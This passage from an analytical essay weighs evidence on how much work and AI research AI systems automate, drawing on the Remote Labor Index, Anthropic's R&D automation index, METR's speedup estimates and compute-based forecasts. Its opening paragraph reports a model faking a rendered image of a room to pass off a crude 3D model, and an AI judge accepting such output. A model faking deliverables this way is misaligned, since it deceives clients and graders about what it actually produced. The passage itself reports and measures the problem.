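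Human judges are expensive, but replacing them with AI can change the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched people's verdicts on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% of the projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and the 3D model submitted with it was a crude, untextured shape. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GDPval, its test of AI on professional work. The test's automated grader agreed with industry experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

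### What a project score leaves out

A 41% automation rate doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of cognitive work, or even of remote work. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, the RLI includes no conversations with clients and no assignments that run for months. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect scores to rise along with AI's real usefulness, but find the tasks too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can replace whole professions.

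A test by Epoch AI supports their caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. One of those two, Fable 5.2, had just matched professionals on 41% of the RLI.

In another way, the RLI understates what AI can do, because a deliverable with one bad part counts as a complete failure. Suppose a project has ten parts and AI succeeds at each independently. If it succeeds at 69% of parts, it completes 2.5% of projects, and if it succeeds at a little under 92%, it completes 41%. The automation rate could therefore rise sixteenfold when the share of parts that AI can do rises by only a third. Real projects aren't this simple, but the ones AI still struggles with most do have many files that must be consistent with one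 another, such as a 3D model of a house.

Davidson defines tasks at the level of such parts, so AI might score well above 41% on his measure for this kind of work. However, a firm can readily use AI for nine parts out of ten only if it can cheaply find and fix the tenth. The same difficulty with partial automation led Davidson to choose a smaller gap.

The RLI also gives a $200 logo the same weight as a $5,000 building design, whereas Davidson weights by earnings. The median project paid $200 but the average was about $600, so a minority of expensive projects accounts for much of the value. Equal weighting may matter less than it seems, because among the models tested up to July, success did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Weighting by hours therefore probably wouldn't have lowered the scores much.

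That finding is also a problem for forecasts based on task length. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons fit software work reasonably well but don't fit the RLI. AI can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet it finishes some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Davidson expected a wide gap mainly because AI's strengths are uneven, and they are uneven within this single set of remote jobs too.

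### Research inside Anthropic

AI companies can observe automation in their own work. Anthropic, for example, has published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

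Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The share of research that AI has automated is therefore zero, about a quarter or more than 90%, depending on how much human involvement the definition allows. Work that someone still supervises isn't automated in Davidson's sense, though it may be close if the supervision takes little time.

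The ratings also come from Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. A model may misjudge its own contribution, and written records probably miss some of the thinking and conversation in which researchers decide what to do.

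The share of code that AI writes is even easier to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, a figure that was widely repeated. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a viral post that turned this into a claim about 80% of engineers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher number in its headline, but also reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code and that the real productivity gain was unclear. If people still decide what to build and check that it works, AI can write nearly all the code while doing a much smaller share of the job.

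### What the speedup implies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check on these figures. It found the roughly twofold speedup behind the latest AI Futures forecasts. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate is that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

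In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

The table converts a speedup into a share of research tasks by inverting Davidson's formula for the boost from automation. It uses METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale.

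| Total acceleration | Part due to AI | Share automated, if each task helps as much as possible | Share automated, if each helps as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.08× | 3% | 7% |
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 9% | 24% |
| 1.9× | 1.7× | 16% | 40% |
| 2.9× | 2.3× | 25% | 57% |

Anthropic's 26% is well within the range for METR's main estimate. This is mild support for the index, since a true share of 10% or 50% would also fit some row of the table. The formula also has errors in both directions. It ignores AI that helps people without taking over their tasks, which is most of what happens at Anthropic, so the true share could be lower. It also ignores shortages of compute for experiments, and if these hold research back, AI must have automated a larger share of tasks to produce the same speedup.

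Anthropic and METR have disagreed about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

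METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A count of the tasks AI can do is a poor guide to how long it will take to automate those contributions.

### From tasks to output

Anthropic's figures show smaller gains in final output than in the work that leads to it. Its engineers produce eight times as much code, and staff with access to the best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive. But the models improve about twice as fast, and AI accounts for only part of that speedup.

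*My picture of the present in AI*, a post written before METR's assessment, describes the same pattern with smaller numbers, estimating that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only about 1.15. Those figures would fit together if engineering took up about a third of the time needed for progress and AI sped up nothing else. In that case, even infinitely fast engineering would raise the overall pace by a factor of only about 1.5. METR's main estimate implies a larger effect from AI, so either AI now speeds up other parts of research too, or engineering was a bigger constraint than the post assumed.

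For ordinary firms, the cost of failed attempts can cancel the benefit of successful ones. The testers allowed up to $150 per RLI project for Fable 5 and $50 for most other models. If every attempt used the full budget, each acceptable deliverable would cost the budget divided by the automation rate.

| Model | Budget per attempt | Automation rate | Cost per acceptable project |
|---|---|---|---|
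| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if it had the same budget as Fable 5 | $150 | 41.3% | $360 |

The professionals charged about $600 on average. At that price, a client who could not predict which projects Fable 5 would complete, and so tried it on all of them, would have lost money, even though it could do nearly one in six. These costs also leave out the time people spend checking the work, which AI judges are not yet reliable enough to take over. Using AI starts to make financial sense with a model that succeeds 41% of the time. AI performance can therefore improve for some time with little effect on output, until a small further improvement makes using it profitable.

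The number of people using AI doesn't measure the share of tasks it can automate. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a firm that has automated its accounts.

### Crox's predictions

The table compares the share of AI research and development tasks in Crox's central scenario with the measurements nearest to its dates.

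| Measurement | Around the end of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crox's central scenario | 10% | 20% |
| Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Anthropic's research with no person involved | – | 0% (August) |
| Share implied by METR's main estimate | – | 16–40% (October) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October) | 41% (November) |

The prediction for 2026 looks accurate if supervised work counts as automated. Anthropic's index passed 20% several months early, and METR's main estimate is also consistent with a share of 20%. The prediction was far too high if automation means that no person is involved. The RLI serves only as a comparison because it contains little AI research.

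Crox's figure for 2025 looks too high by either standard. But his prediction concerned what AI could readily automate, while Anthropic's index measures how people actually used it. Some of the rise after February may have come from staff learning to delegate work that existing models could already do. In that case, the share of tasks AI could automate at the end of 2025 was higher than 1%, and its ability then increased less steeply than the index did.

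His assumption that AI would speed up progress very little until it did more than 80% of research looks worse. The effect METR attributes to AI is within the range that Davidson's formula gives for automating just 20% of tasks.

### Evidence for a narrow or a wide gap

The speed of these increases is the best evidence for a narrow gap. On a curve with Crox's 6 OOMs of effective compute between 1% and 100% automation, going from 1% to 26% takes about 2.3 OOMs, but at twelvefold growth a year, Anthropic would have gained only about half an OOM between February and August. On the same curve, the RLI's rise from 2.5% to 41% should take 2.6 OOMs, but it took about 1.1.

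If these scores measured the share of tasks correctly, the whole curve would have to be compressed to match them. The gap between 20% and 100% automation would then be about 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute according to Anthropic's index and 1.7 according to the RLI, compared with Davidson's best guess of 4. If compute grew twelvefold a year, AI would cross either gap in under two years.

Both estimates are probably too low. The RLI exaggerates steady improvement because a project has to be good throughout to count. Anthropic's index can jump when a lot of work moves from just below AL4 to just above it, which can easily happen when most work is already at AL3. Both scores could also rise more slowly in future, because the remaining projects or research tasks may be much harder than those AI has just learned to do.

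In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves in jumps. They had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official American list of occupations. They found little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Most progress was continuous and spread across many kinds of work.

The study's results are consistent with either a narrow or a wide gap between the first and last tasks that AI can automate. If AI improves on most tasks together, many of them may reach a usable standard at about the same time, which would make the gap narrow. But if AI improves slowly on each task, the first and last could still reach that standard years apart. The sample also covers only tasks that a language model can address, which leaves out those most likely to be automated last. The study is therefore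 better evidence about the lower part of the curve than about the top.

The main evidence for a wide gap is what AI still can't do. The best model fails at nearly three-fifths of the tasks in the RLI, including some that professionals finish quickly, and no tested model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Low revenue is weaker evidence, because a new technology with falling prices would earn little compared with wages even if the gap were narrow.

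### The missing compute figures

Placing any of these scores on the curve requires knowing the model's training compute, which the leading laboratories rarely publish. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable estimates for recent models and speculated that Mythos took around 1e27 FLOP. That is four to five times the compute of the largest 2026 training run implied by the growth rate Alexander uses.

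The error from algorithms is much larger. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a run of 1e27 FLOP is worth about 7e29 effective FLOP. That is just below the start of Davidson's best-guess curve, so a score of 41% on paid projects looks like strong evidence against the curve. But if algorithms have improved tenfold a year, the same run is worth 1e33 effective FLOP, and the curve predicts 37%.

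The estimates of the gap are a little less sensitive, since they need only the growth in effective compute between two dates. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 to 10 a year, the RLI implies a gap of 1.1 to 2.5 OOMs. This range still assumes that the models being compared followed the general trend. Mythos may have been an unusually large step up in compute for Anthropic. If so, the effective compute of the company's models grew by more than half an OOM between February and August, and its index implies a wider gap.

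The compute used to run the models also complicates the comparison. The RLI's testers changed both the models and the amount of work they allowed per project, so we can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from training. Testing several models with published training compute on the same projects, with the same limit on work per project, would separate the two effects.
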